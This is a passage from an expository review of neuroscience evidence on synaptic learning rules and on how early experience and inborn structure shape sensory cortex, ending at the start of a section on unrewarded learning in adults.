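When Dembitskaya and colleagues raised the pairing rate to 5 per second, the depression disappeared, and at 10 per second the synapses strengthened regardless of which cell fired first. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment on synapses between neurons in layer 5 of the rat visual cortex, in which the intervals between paired spikes varied at random. Low rates caused depression and high rates caused potentiation, much as in the BCM rule.

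Real neurons also fire irregularly. Graupner and Ostojic (2013), in *Natural firing patterns reduce sensitivity of synaptic plasticity to spike-timing*, argued from models fitted to slice data that regular protocols exaggerate how much precise timing matters. Dembitskaya and colleagues tested this by presenting pairs at random times while keeping the interval within each pair fixed. The table gives the size of the response, as a percentage of baseline, after 100 pairings at an average of three per second.

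| Which cell fired first | Approximate interval | Regular pairings | Irregular pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving cell | 140–170 ms | 101% | 131% |
| Receiving cell | 80–100 ms | 101% | 132% |
| Sending cell | 25–35 ms | 80% | 145% |
| Sending cell | 90–100 ms | 100% | 144% |
| Sending cell | 160 ms | 106% | 140% |

All the changes after irregular pairings were statistically significant, but none of those after regular pairings were. Each figure comes from only 6 to 10 cells, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, but irregular firing clearly removed the dependence on which cell fired first.

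The explanation seems to be that calcium from one pair has not cleared before the next arrives. At three evenly spaced pairs per second, the gap is always 333 milliseconds. With random timing at the same average rate, 36% of gaps are shorter than 150 milliseconds, and calcium builds up during these bursts. When the researchers removed the isolated pairs and kept only the bursts, the synapses strengthened about as much, with roughly 40% fewer pairs.

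The way synaptic change depends on firing rate may be matched to the brain area. Deperrois and Graupner (2020), in *Short-term depression and long-term plasticity together tune sensitive range of synaptic plasticity*, fitted a calcium model to slice data from the visual cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. In the model, synapses in each area were most sensitive to changes in firing rate and spike timing at the firing rates typical of that area.

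*Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* (Dorman and Blackwell, 2022) describes a more detailed simulation, in which a model striatal neuron received spike trains recorded from the cortex of living animals. On every repetition, the simulation shifted each spike by a random amount, with a standard deviation of up to 200 milliseconds. The plasticity was robust to these shifts, and firing rates over the course of a trial predicted well which synapses strengthened. If this holds in real neurons, it helps premise 2, because a rule that depended on millisecond precision might not work with the variable activity that natural scenes evoke.

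### Calcium levels and living animals

A more awkward problem is that most experiments on spike timing have kept slices in fluid with 2 to 3 millimolar (mM) calcium, while the fluid in a young rodent's brain contains about 1.3 to 1.8 mM. In *Synaptic plasticity rules with physiological calcium levels*, Inglebert, Aljadeff and colleagues (2020) repeated the standard experiment in slices of rat hippocampus at different calcium concentrations. At 3 mM they found the familiar rule, with potentiation for one order of spikes and depression for the other. At 1.8 mM both orders caused depression, and at 1.3 mM neither had any effect.

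The familiar rule returned at low calcium when the researchers raised the pairing rate from 0.3 per second to between 5 and 10, or made the receiving cell fire three or four spikes each time. So the synapses could still learn from joint activity, but only if the pairings were more frequent or included more spikes.

These synapses are in the hippocampus, and evidence from the cortex is weaker. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* reports a similar result, but in a simulation. Reducing calcium to 1.2 mM made the simulated changes at synapses between layer 5 neurons smaller. Potentiation then required at least 30 pairings per second, and depression at least 20. Cortical neurons mostly fire fewer than five spikes per second, so if the model is right, only brief bursts would change the synapses.

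Experiments in living animals avoid the calcium problem because the brain sets its own calcium level. In *Changing the responses of cortical neurons from sub- to suprathreshold*, Pawlak, Greenberg and colleagues (2013) recorded from neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the visual cortex of anaesthetised rats. They flashed a bar at one of four positions about 40 times and each time injected a current that made the neuron spike. The neuron's response to the bar grew by 22.5% on average if the spike came after the response peaked, and shrank by 26.4% if the spike came before the peak.

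The changes also affected the neurons' firing. Of the 15 neurons that received the later spike, eight began to fire in response to the paired bar, which they had never done before. The positions that made neurons fire also shifted towards the paired position. This is the best evidence here that joint activity can change the receptive field of a neuron in the visual cortex. But the experimenters forced the spikes, so it doesn't show how often ordinary vision produces suitable pairings. Other results from living animals are less encouraging. In an experiment on the somatosensory cortex of adult rats, described by Inglebert and Debanne, potentiation was rare and depression faded within 5 to 10 minutes.

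### Homeostasis

The decay term in Oja's rule counteracts runaway growth immediately. Neurons have a well-documented mechanism of their own, homeostatic scaling, but it is slow.

In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues grew rat cortical neurons in a dish and blocked inhibition with a drug. The neurons fired more at first. Over 48 hours, their responses to single packets of transmitter became smaller and their firing rates returned almost to normal. Blocking the neurons' activity made these responses larger. A neuron's synapses changed in strength by roughly the same factor, which would preserve the ratios between their strengths and therefore whatever pattern the neuron had learned.

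Potentiation takes minutes, so a correction that takes a day or two may arrive too late. The BCM rule shows why, since its sliding threshold is also a homeostatic mechanism. Suppose a neuron has a single, constant input of 1, so that its response y equals its weight. The response and the threshold θ then follow

dy/dt = ηy(y − θ)

τ dθ/dt = y² − θ

The neuron is in equilibrium when y and the threshold θ are both 1. If y rises slightly, it keeps rising at a rate of about η until the threshold catches up, which takes about τ. The equilibrium is stable to small disturbances only if τ is less than 1/η, so the threshold must adapt faster than the synapse. If 1/η is 10 minutes and τ is a day, any small disturbance grows.

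In simulations of larger networks, Friedemann Zenke, Guillaume Hennequin and Wulfram Gerstner similarly found in 2013 that recurrent networks with a realistic spike-timing rule remained stable only if homeostasis detected changes in firing rate within seconds to minutes. Other mechanisms presumably keep real neurons stable until homeostasis takes effect. One candidate is the weakening of synapses next to strengthened ones, which occurred in Dorman and Blackwell's simulations. Which mechanism stabilises the neurons matters for premise 1, because a ceiling on each weight and a decay term like Oja's can lead to different weights.

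### Chemical signals that gate learning

Neurons that release dopamine, noradrenaline or acetylcholine reach large parts of the brain, and these chemicals alter plasticity. For example, researchers have stimulated synapses in hippocampal slices with spike patterns from place cells, which are hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Inglebert and Debanne report that in one such experiment the patterns caused potentiation only when a drug that imitates acetylcholine was present. In another, activating a type of dopamine receptor turned depression into potentiation at the synapses between hippocampal areas CA3 and CA1.

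The chemical can arrive after the activity. Joint activity leaves a temporary trace at the synapse, called an eligibility trace, which a later signal can convert into a lasting change. Piette and colleagues give durations of about one second at synapses from the cortex to the striatum, five seconds in the neocortex and up to 10 minutes in the hippocampus. A simple model is

τ de/dt = −e + xy

dw/dt = ηMe

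where e is the trace, x and y are the activities of the two cells, and M is the level of the chemical. If the trace decays with a time constant of five seconds, a pulse of dopamine five seconds after the activity has 37% of the effect of an immediate one.

The synapse now learns the correlations that occur when M is high, which may not be those of the environment as a whole. Suppose an animal spends half its time in each of two situations, in which the covariance matrices of its inputs are

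C₁ = [2 1; 1 2] and C₂ = [2 −1; −1 2]

The average of the two is [2 0; 0 2], which shows no correlation. A neuron with Oja's rule learns (1, 1) if dopamine is present only in the first situation, and (1, −1) if it is present only in the second. Two animals in the same world could therefore learn different components because they find different things rewarding. This is a more general version of the problem that McClelland's reward-modulated rule raises for premise 5.

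### One event and several seconds of input

The synapses from CA3 to CA1 can also change without repeated joint activity. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues recorded from inside CA1 neurons while mice ran on a treadmill. Sometimes a neuron's dendrites produced a plateau potential, a large, prolonged depolarisation that lets in calcium. After one or a few plateaus at the same spot on the treadmill, the neuron became a place cell for the area around that spot. Triggering plateaus by injecting current could have the same effect. In brain slices, the researchers strengthened synapses by pairing input with a plateau, even when the two did not overlap in time.

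In behavioural time scale plasticity, according to Piette and colleagues, a single plateau can strengthen inputs that were active seconds before or after it. If a mouse runs at 20 centimetres per second, inputs active two seconds before the plateau represent a place 40 centimetres back along the track. The effect is stronger for inputs active before the plateau than for those active after it, so the neuron may come to signal a place before the animal reaches it.

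Aaron Milstein, Magee and colleagues reported in 2021 that plateaus could also move an existing place field. Weak inputs near the plateau became stronger, while inputs that were already strong could become weaker. When the researchers altered the neuron's voltage, they found that the outcome depended on the current strength of each synapse and not on how active the neuron had been. Correlation between the two connected cells therefore did not drive the change, so a Hebbian rule does not explain these results, even with a long eligibility trace.

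The plateau's trigger determines which few seconds of experience the neuron stores. Piette and colleagues list strong input, reduced inhibition of the dendrites and suitable neuromodulators as possible causes, and say plateaus typically occur in new environments and in places with information relevant to a task. This evidence comes from the hippocampus, and synapses in the sensory cortex that learn object features may well behave differently. Still, this non-Hebbian plasticity is one of the clearest examples of synaptic change in a behaving animal.

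### Different rules in one neuron

*Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama, 2025) reports that two plasticity rules operate in the same neurons of the mouse motor cortex. The neurons are pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in layers 2 and 3. Their apical dendrites extend towards the surface of the brain, and their basal dendrites branch out near the cell body.

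*Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which mice learned over two weeks to press a lever for water when they heard a tone. The researchers imaged individual synapses with one fluorescent sensor for incoming glutamate and another for calcium in the receiving neuron, so they could compare each synapse's activity with its later change in strength.

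Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, as a Hebbian rule predicts. Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active together with nearby synapses. Blocking the neurons' spikes reduced potentiation at the basal synapses but not at the apical ones. This experiment tested a cause of the changes, whereas the first comparison showed only what predicted them.

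The apical rule is local, but it is not Hebbian in this report's sense because it doesn't require the receiving neuron to fire. It still depends on correlations between inputs. In a simple version, the change at synapse i is proportional to xᵢ multiplied by the summed activity of its neighbours, so the average change is proportional to the sum of input i's covariances with them. But these neighbours are only a small selection of the neuron's inputs. Suppose input A is correlated with B but not with C. A's synapse strengthens if it is next to B's on the dendrite, but not if it is next to C's. The placement of synapses therefore determines which entries of the covariance matrix affect learning.

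Other experiments have also found differences between compartments. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, taught mice to fear a sound, then recorded calcium in the dendrites of their auditory cortex. Responses to sound increased in the outermost apical branches but not in the basal dendrites. In the amygdala, a region involved in fear, *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity during associative learning* (2022) reports that fear learning changed dendrites and cell bodies differently, and that local inhibition controlled these changes. Both studies measured responses in parts of neurons rather than the strength of individual synapses, so their evidence about the rules is less direct than that of Wright and colleagues.

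Some synapses may stop learning. MIT's *Finding some stability in adaptable brains* describes experiments in mice in which the synapses carrying visual input from the thalamus to pyramidal neurons in the cortex became stable a few weeks after the animals first opened their eyes. These synapses never stabilised in mice kept in the dark for their first weeks. A learning rule that holds for these synapses early in life may therefore not predict well how they behave in adults.

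### Inferring a rule from its results

Researchers can't watch most synapses change, so some have tried to infer the changes from neural activity. Sukbin Lim and colleagues (2015) compared the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area for recognising objects, to new and familiar images. They ranked each neuron's responses within each set of images and assumed that learning had preserved the ranking. Under that assumption, the difference between responses of equal rank showed how learning changes a response of a given size.

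The rule that Lim and colleagues inferred weakens synapses when the receiving neuron responds weakly and strengthens them when it responds strongly. The threshold between the two was higher in neurons whose responses were stronger and more variable on average. This resembles BCM plasticity, and the neurons were in a part of the brain that matters for premise 4. But the researchers measured firing rates, so they had to assume which synapses were responsible for the change.

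A newer approach infers the learning rule from the whole course of learning. Yash Mehta and colleagues (2024) wrote the change in a synapse as a flexible function of activity, weight and reward, then adjusted the function until a simulated network reproduced the observed learning. In tests with artificial data, the method recovered known rules, including Oja's. When they applied it to the choices of fruit flies learning where to find a reward, the best-fitting rule included a term for active forgetting, which earlier models lacked.

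The final state of a circuit is much less informative about which rules produced it. Basile Confavreux and colleagues (2023) searched millions of possible rules for networks of excitatory and inhibitory spiking neurons, in which several kinds of connection changed at once. Thousands of combinations of rules kept the activity and the weights within biologically plausible limits. A researcher who saw only that a network was stable and had normal firing rates couldn't tell which combination had produced it.

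The same ambiguity affects receptive fields. Since backpropagation can learn the same subspace as a Hebbian rule, finding principal components in a brain would not show that its synapses are Hebbian. To distinguish the rules, researchers need to record synapses as they change, or interfere with a signal that only one rule uses, as Wright and colleagues did when they blocked spikes.

### Local, Hebbian and driven by correlations

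The best-supported part of premise 2 is that the learning rules are local. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* treats it as established that synapses have access only to local information, and none of these experiments requires them to have more. Even a plateau reaches the synapse as a change in voltage and calcium. But locality is a weak constraint, because a local signal can carry information about reward, novelty or the animal's goals. We therefore can't infer what a rule learns from the fact that it is local.

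Some cortical synapses are Hebbian, including the basal synapses in Wright and colleagues' experiment and probably those that Pawlak and colleagues changed. But the linear rule in Nellessen and Kirchner's derivation describes even these synapses poorly. The evidence favours rules in which weak joint activity leaves a synapse unchanged or weakens it, and only bursts or high firing rates strengthen it. Such rules are closer to BCM, which can discount the covariance matrix and learn higher-order structure instead.

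The idea that sensory correlations alone drive synaptic changes has the least support. Neuromodulators determine when activity can change a synapse, the synapse's position on the dendrite determines which correlations it can detect, and its current strength can reverse the direction of change. A purely statistical description might still be adequate for a particular set of synapses at one stage of life, if these other influences stay roughly constant. Recordings from single synapses can't show whether that ever happens in the sensory cortex, because it depends on development and experience.

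## How early experience and inborn structure shape the cortex

Premise 3 is that experience makes the brain's circuits match the environment. Finding a match doesn't establish this, because something other than experience could have caused it. *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence* contrasts two extreme possibilities: natural selection could have fixed sensory neurons' receptive fields over many generations, or each animal could develop them from its own experience.

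Researchers can test whether early experience shapes what cortical neurons respond to, or merely permits their development, by changing what a young animal sees or hears. If experience shapes their responses, the neurons should become selective for the features present in the altered environment.

### Kittens raised with stripes

Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1970. They kept kittens in the dark except for about five hours a day, which each kitten spent inside a tall cylinder with striped walls. Some kittens saw only vertical stripes and others only horizontal ones, and a wide collar stopped them from seeing their own bodies. Blakemore and Cooper later recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of two of the cats. Most of the neurons preferred orientations close to the one the cat had seen, and none preferred an orientation within 20°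 of the perpendicular.

Suppose a kitten that would normally have 100 neurons, 25 tuned to each of four orientations, grows up seeing only vertical stripes. If most of the neurons that respond then prefer vertical, experience may have retuned some neurons to vertical, which would be instruction, or the neurons tuned to the other three orientations may have stopped responding.

| Preferred orientation | Normal | Unused neurons fall silent | Neurons change their tuning |
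|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 25 | 25 (42%) | 42 (42%) |
| Each diagonal | 25 | 15 (25%) | 25 (25%) |
| Horizontal | 25 | 5 (8%) | 8 (8%) |
| All responsive neurons | 100 | 60 | 100 |

Recordings could show the same percentages whether neurons changed their preferred orientation or fell silent, because an electrode samples only some of the neurons it passes and silent ones are easy to miss. Blakemore and Cooper argued against silencing because they had found no large unresponsive regions.

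Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk repeated the cylinder experiment in 1975, with precautions against bias in choosing which neurons to record, and did not find the effect. Stryker, Sherk and two colleagues published a larger study in 1978. According to Softky and Kammen's *Can Simple Cells Learn Curves?*, they concluded that changes in the neurons' tuning after stripe rearing fit both explanations equally well.

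In 1999 Frank Sengpiel, Petra Stawinski and Tobias Bonhoeffer used a camera to measure slight changes in the light that active cortex reflects, which let them map preferred orientations across its surface instead of sampling neurons. In cats raised in a cylinder with stripes of one orientation, every orientation still had some territory, but the one on the cylinder took up to twice the area of the one at right angles to it. If this difference arose only because neurons tuned to the unseen orientation had fallen silent, about half of that orientation's territory would be unresponsive. Sengpiel and colleagues concluded that some neurons had probably shifted their preference towards the stripes. Experience was therefore partly instructive, although a lot of cortex remained tuned to orientations that the cats had never seen in the cylinder.

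Softky and Kammen suggested an experiment that could produce a result silencing would have trouble explaining. They simulated a neuron with about 400 synapses and a Hebbian rule, and showed it roughly a million images. When the images contained only circular rings, the neuron's receptive field became a curved arc. Recordings from normally raised kittens had shown no curved receptive fields, so finding them in kittens that had seen only rings would suggest that experience had created something new. But they advised caution because they had not simulated the competing explanation.

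Their model neuron also developed an oriented receptive field when its input was random noise, filtered roughly as the retina filters an image. An oriented receptive field therefore doesn't prove that a neuron has learned from edges. Experiments in animals support this conclusion. According to Matteucci, Piasini and Zoccolan (2024), in *Unsupervised learning of mid-level visual representations*, sparse coding predicts that animals deprived of lines and contours will not develop normal V1 receptive fields. Kittens raised with scattered dots did have somewhat fewer orientation-tuned neurons, but more recent experiments in ferrets found no impairment.

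### Films with the frames out of order

The trace rule and slow feature analysis both require successive views to be related. Matteucci and Zoccolan (2020), in *Unsupervised experience with temporal continuity of the visual environment*, tested whether the developing cortex requires this too. They kept 18 newborn rats in the dark from the day their eyes opened until they were 60 days old, except for four hours a day when the rats were surrounded by screens. Eight rats saw natural films, and the other ten saw the same films with the frames scrambled.

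Scrambling changed the relation between successive frames but not the covariances within a frame. V1's simple cells respond to an edge with a particular orientation at one place, while its complex cells respond to such an edge anywhere within a small region. The rats that had seen scrambled films had far fewer complex cells, and the ones they had were less tolerant of changes in position. Their simple cells developed normally.

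This is strong evidence that a specific statistical property of the input affects what neurons learn. If flicker or the lack of smooth motion had harmed the cortex generally, the simple cells should have been impaired too. Experience was instructive here in that the order of the images mattered, not just the amount of visual stimulation. But the experiment only removed a regularity. A more demanding test would replace it with an artificial one and check whether neurons learn it.

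Cats raised under a strobe light, which breaks up motion in a similar way, give a comparable result. *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation* notes that the spatial receptive fields of their simple cells were wider than usual but otherwise normal. Newborn chicks also seem to depend on continuity. Matteucci and colleagues report that chicks recognised an object from more viewpoints if they had grown up watching it rotate smoothly, and that faster rotation made their recognition less tolerant of changes in viewpoint.

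The importance of the input's content can also change with age. *Development of visual motion integration involves coordination of multiple cortical stages* describes how V1 neurons in ferrets and cats need visual experience to become properly selective for the direction of motion. To test whether this experience was instructive, researchers opened the eyes of young ferrets early and showed them gratings that jumped between positions in a scrambled sequence. Neurons in the least mature animals became selective for these artificial sequences, while those in slightly older ferrets developed ordinary direction selectivity. The same stimulus was therefore instructive for the younger ferrets and permissive for the older ones, all within days of the age at which ferrets' eyes normally open.

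### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Face-selective neurons are more relevant to natural abstractions than edge detectors are, since "face" is an ordinary human concept. Monkeys have several small regions in the inferior temporal cortex, called face patches, that respond more to faces than to other objects. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* describes repeated scans of four normally raised macaques, two of them starting at 10 days old. Their face patches appeared gradually over the first five or six months.

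Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques without letting them see faces. Their caretakers wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The macaques' surroundings were otherwise rich, with toys, frequent handling and play. The researchers later compared fMRI scans of these macaques with those of four normally raised monkeys.

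The normally raised monkeys had four or five face patches in consistent places. The deprived monkeys had weak, variable or no face-selective responses. The researchers also tested whether each monkey's map of face preference was consistent across days, excluding the parts of the region that preferred objects. Maps from different days correlated at 0.72 in the normally raised monkeys and at 0.02 in the deprived ones. Yet the deprived monkeys had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. Their hand-selective areas averaged 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in the normally raised monkeys.

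When photographs contained both faces and hands, the normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces and the deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The normally raised monkeys already looked more at faces before they had face patches.

Arcaro and colleagues explain face patches with an inborn map and learned habits of looking. At birth, the inferior temporal cortex already has a map of the visual field, with some parts representing the centre of gaze and others the edges. Infants learn that faces are important and look straight at them. Faces therefore repeatedly activate the parts of the map that represent the centre of gaze, and synapses there become selective for faces. This would explain why face patches form in the same places in different animals without any inborn template of a face. In *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network*, Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone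 (2019) argue more generally that the same rules wire face regions and the rest of the cortex.

However, the deprived monkeys might have been born with the beginnings of face patches that disappeared without use. Arcaro and colleagues allow for this by concluding that experience is necessary for the formation "or maintenance" of the patches, but they consider such a loss unlikely because nobody has found face patches at birth. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, later exposure to faces didn't fully restore the patches, which could mean that the monkeys had missed a sensitive period.

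The behavioural evidence is disputed too. Yoichi Sugita had earlier raised Japanese macaques without letting them see faces. *Face processing in animal models* reports that the monkeys still preferred faces and treats this as evidence of an inborn mechanism. Arcaro and colleagues point out that the deprived animals' preference was not statistically significant. In both accounts, experience had a large effect, since the monkeys came to prefer whichever kind of face, human or monkey, they saw after the deprivation.

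Experience can determine which category a neuron responds to. The best evidence comes from categories that natural selection could not have built into the brain. Monkeys trained intensively on artificial symbols early in life developed patches of cortex selective for those symbols, and literate people have a region selective for text. Both cases involve training, usually with feedback or reward, so they don't show that sensory correlations alone are enough.

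A network can also become selective for a category absent from its training images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image containing a face from the training set of AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. The network still developed face-selective units, although they were less specific to faces than usual, and it could still categorise faces and tell them apart without a significant deficit. Features learned from other objects were apparently enough for this. The monkeys also saw plenty of other objects but did not develop normal face patches, so the network does not reliably predict how deprivation affects a monkey's cortex.

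### Rats raised with one tone

In the primary auditory cortex, neurons tuned to similar sound frequencies lie close together, forming a map of frequency. In 2001 Li Zhang, Shaowen Bao and Michael Merzenich found that in rat pups exposed to pulses of a single tone, more of this map became tuned to frequencies near that tone. Pulses of white noise, which contain all frequencies at once, left the map disordered and the neurons less selective.

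The tone was instructive, since its frequency determined which part of the map expanded. As with the striped cylinders, it modified a map the animals would have developed anyway. Experience can also be permissive in hearing. Edward Chang and Merzenich reported in 2003 that continuous background noise delayed the development of rats' auditory cortex well past the usual age. A pulsed tone could still reorganise the maps when the rats were adults, so the sensitive period apparently hadn't ended.

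A larger cortical representation of a sound doesn't necessarily improve perception of it. Yoon Han, Bao and colleagues (2007) took rats that had been raised hearing one tone and trained them to tell similar frequencies apart. They were worse than normal near the tone they had grown up with and better at neighbouring frequencies. If many neurons shift their tuning towards the same frequency, fewer of them change their response when that frequency changes slightly.

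### Selectivity before sight

Much of the visual system is in place before an animal sees anything. Matteucci and colleagues note that V1 neurons in most species already have orientation and direction selectivity when the eyes open, although ferrets lack direction selectivity at that point. Visual experience then seems necessary to sharpen and maintain this selectivity, and dark rearing also affects the connections between neurons.

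The retina is active even before the eyes open. Bursts of spontaneous activity, called retinal waves, spread across it from one ganglion cell to its neighbours, so cells that are close together tend to fire at about the same time. A Hebbian rule could then keep connections from neighbouring cells together and produce an orderly map of the visual field before the animal has seen anything.

The same idea could explain how inputs from the two eyes separate into layers of the lateral geniculate nucleus. Suppose a neuron has one input from each eye, a wave activates each input 10% of the time, and waves never arrive from both eyes at once. If activity is 1 during a wave and 0 otherwise, each input has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The product of the two inputs is always zero, so their covariance is 0 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01. The covariance matrix is therefore

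C = [0.09 −0.01; −0.01 0.09]

The first principal component of the two eyes' inputs is (1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.10, while (1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 0.08. Under Oja's rule, the difference between the two weights grows. An excitatory synapse can't have a negative weight, so one weight falls to zero and the neuron then responds to only one eye.

Once the eyes open, they usually receive similar images, so the covariance becomes positive. The same rule now favours equal weights for both eyes, (1, 1). The separation learned from waves therefore lasts only if the unused connections have disappeared or can no longer grow.

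Williams reports in *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision* that retinal waves in newborn mice at first travel in random directions, but flow consistently in one direction in the days before the eyes open. The researchers who found this think the consistent flow helps set up the circuits for detecting motion. A scene moves across the retina in a similar direction when an animal runs forward, so the retina seems to produce a rough imitation of later visual input.

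A more abstract calculation suggests that waves could also produce complex cells. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* applied slow feature analysis to simulated waves and found features that responded to an orientation regardless of its exact position. The paper predicted that complex cells might exist at birth or soon after, especially in animals such as horses and giraffes, whose young can follow their mothers within an hour. Retinal waves could also explain why the rats raised on scrambled films had some complex cells, since nothing had interfered with their waves.

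Researchers have recently tried the same kind of early training in artificial networks. Bernstein Network's *How artificial intelligence can learn from mice* (2025) describes how Julijana Gjorgjieva's group at the Technical University of Munich trained networks on recordings of a mouse's retinal waves, then on an animated film of a run through a patterned corridor. These networks predicted changes in the wall patterns faster and more accurately than networks trained only on the film, even when total training time was the same. The benefit also appeared with footage from a camera on a roaming cat.

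This supports the idea that the waves contain statistical structure useful for predicting real motion. It doesn't show which synaptic rule, if any, extracts this structure in a mouse. The circuits of the developing retina produce the structure before the animal has ever seen a corridor.

### Visual categories in two-month-old infants

These influences are hard to separate in human infants. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used fMRI to scan 130 awake infants at about two months of age, and many of them again at nine months. After removing scans with too much head movement, they compared data from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds with data from 17 adults.

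The infants saw 36 pictures, three from each of 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees, food and shopping carts. The researchers left out human faces because people probably have specialised mechanisms for processing them. Each picture grew larger over three seconds to hold the infant's attention.

The researchers used representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by whether they treat the same pairs of stimuli as alike or different. For each of the 630 possible pairs of 36 pictures, they measured how similar the two patterns of activity across a brain region were. The resulting table of similarities contains information about category if, for example, two cats evoke similar patterns and a cat and a fence evoke different ones. Because the method compares these tables, it can also compare a brain with an artificial network without matching neurons to units.

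At two months, the high-level part of the ventral stream already distinguished between categories, even after the researchers controlled for the size, elongation, colour and compactness of the objects in the pictures. The correlations in the table show how strongly the similarities in this region reflected two broader distinctions, and how closely the infants' similarities matched those of adults.

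| | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Large or small inanimate object | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Match with the adults' similarities | 0.58 | 0.65 | – |

Development didn't proceed in order from simple areas to complex ones. One region that adults use to process objects, on the side of the brain, had no detectable category structure at either age, although it comes before the high-level ventral areas in the usual hierarchy. Signal quality there was similar to that in early visual cortex, so measurement noise probably doesn't explain this result.

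These findings are about groups of infants. In the high-level ventral region, the average correlations between two-month-olds' activity patterns were all smaller than 0.01 in absolute value, and the structure became clear only because the researchers combined thousands of comparisons. They found no sign that an infant's pattern at two months was more similar to its own pattern at nine months than to another infant's. They also chose the pictures partly for evoking strong and distinct responses in adults, which may have made an adult-like pattern easier to detect.

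O'Doherty and colleagues then ran the same pictures through three versions of AlexNet. One was untrained, with random weights, one had learned to classify labelled photographs, and one had learned from photographs without labels. The trained networks matched the brain better than the untrained one at every age, and the high-level ventral region matched their deeper layers best. However, the untrained network matched the early visual cortex of infants better than that of adults. The network trained without labels produced a similar overall pattern, and some of its layers matched the high-level ventral region better in infants than in adults.

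The comparison shows that a network can learn features like the infants' from the statistics of images, but it can't show that the infants learned them that way, because the trained network would match those features just as well if evolution had provided them.

Infants can also learn a lot in two months. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, estimate that a baby sees a new object every 10 seconds for 10 waking hours a day. That is about 216,000 objects in 60 days. They propose that infants use this period to learn general-purpose representations from unlabelled input, much as large AI models do before they are trained on particular tasks.

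However, young infants have blurry vision and limited colour vision. The 12 categories also included crabs and squirrels, and few two-month-olds can have seen many of either. The infants may have learned features from other objects, and those features may happen to distinguish these pictures too, or they may have been born with such features. O'Doherty and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

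Infants born early could help to show whether experience shapes the brain's visual categories. A baby born eight weeks early has had about four months of visual experience by the time it reaches the developmental age of a two-month-old born at term. If its brain distinguishes categories better than the term-born infant's does, learning probably contributed to them. O'Doherty and colleagues scanned some infants born early but have not yet reported this comparison. The results would need cautious interpretation, because these babies had spent time in intensive care and may differ from term-born infants in other ways.

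### Three routes to the same match

A cortex could come to match the statistics of its environment by learning from sensory experience, by learning from activity that the nervous system generates itself, or through natural selection on the genes that control its wiring. These routes can also work together. In *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex*, Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian (2022) suggest that evolution fits the fixed architecture of sensory systems to typical environments, while plasticity adjusts those systems to the environment in which an animal lives.

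Human vision is clearly adapted to higher-order statistics of natural scenes, but the adaptation might have taken place during childhood or over millions of years of evolution. Tesileanu and colleagues review experiments in which people tried to distinguish random noise from textures with correlations among four pixels at a time. People could see the correlations that carried the most information in photographs of the African savannah, and could hardly see those that carried the least.

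The routes do make different predictions about experiments:

| Experiment | Learning from vision | Learning from internal activity | Inherited wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before any vision | No match | Match | Match |
| Change the pattern of retinal waves | Little change | Circuits follow the new pattern | Little change |
| Change the visual environment | Circuits follow the new environment | Little change | Little change |

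Deprivation alone is a weak test of learning, since inherited circuits may also deteriorate without use. Changing the input is a better test, especially if the new input contains something that neither evolution nor retinal waves could have prepared the animal for, such as artificial symbols or an environment of rings. Similarly, blocking retinal waves might stop development for reasons unrelated to their pattern, so it is better to replace them with a different pattern of activity and see whether the circuits change accordingly.

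To identify the synaptic rule as well, researchers would have to interfere with the mechanism during rearing. Matteucci and colleagues note, for example, that closing one eye normally shifts V1 neurons' responses towards the other, and that blocking NMDA receptors prevents this shift. A similar test in rats watching natural films could show whether the development of complex cells depends on the same kind of plasticity.

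A more general argument for learning is that the human genome is too small to specify every synapse in the cortex separately. It has about 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits at two bits each, while the cortex has on the order of 100 trillion synapses. Matteucci and colleagues use this limit to argue that the many complex features in the middle of the visual hierarchy are probably learned. But genes can specify a pattern once and repeat it, or specify a retina that produces waves of activity, so the limit doesn't rule out inborn edge detectors or a rough inborn system of categories.

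Evolution is still a form of adaptation to the environment. If animals with a certain type of retinal wiring see better and leave more offspring, the wiring spreads, and the statistics of natural scenes have influenced it. But reproductive success drives this change, and no synapse can detect it. Natural selection also favours different features from Hebbian learning. A Hebbian synapse strengthens in response to a common correlation even if the correlation is useless to the animal. The outline of a rare predator barely affects the covariance matrix of an animal's visual input, but natural selection could strongly favour a neuron that detects it.

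Evolution shaped the retina that produces retinal waves, and a synaptic rule then learns from those waves. A linear neuron that follows Oja's rule while the waves occur learns the first principal component of their covariance matrix, C_wave. This suits the neuron to the outside world only if the covariance matrix of natural scenes, C_scene, has a similar first component. Any resemblance between the two matrices comes from the evolution of the retina, not from the synaptic rule. A learner with the same rule but without this evolutionary history would need to get the structure from its own input or from a designer.

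## What adult animals learn from exposure without reward

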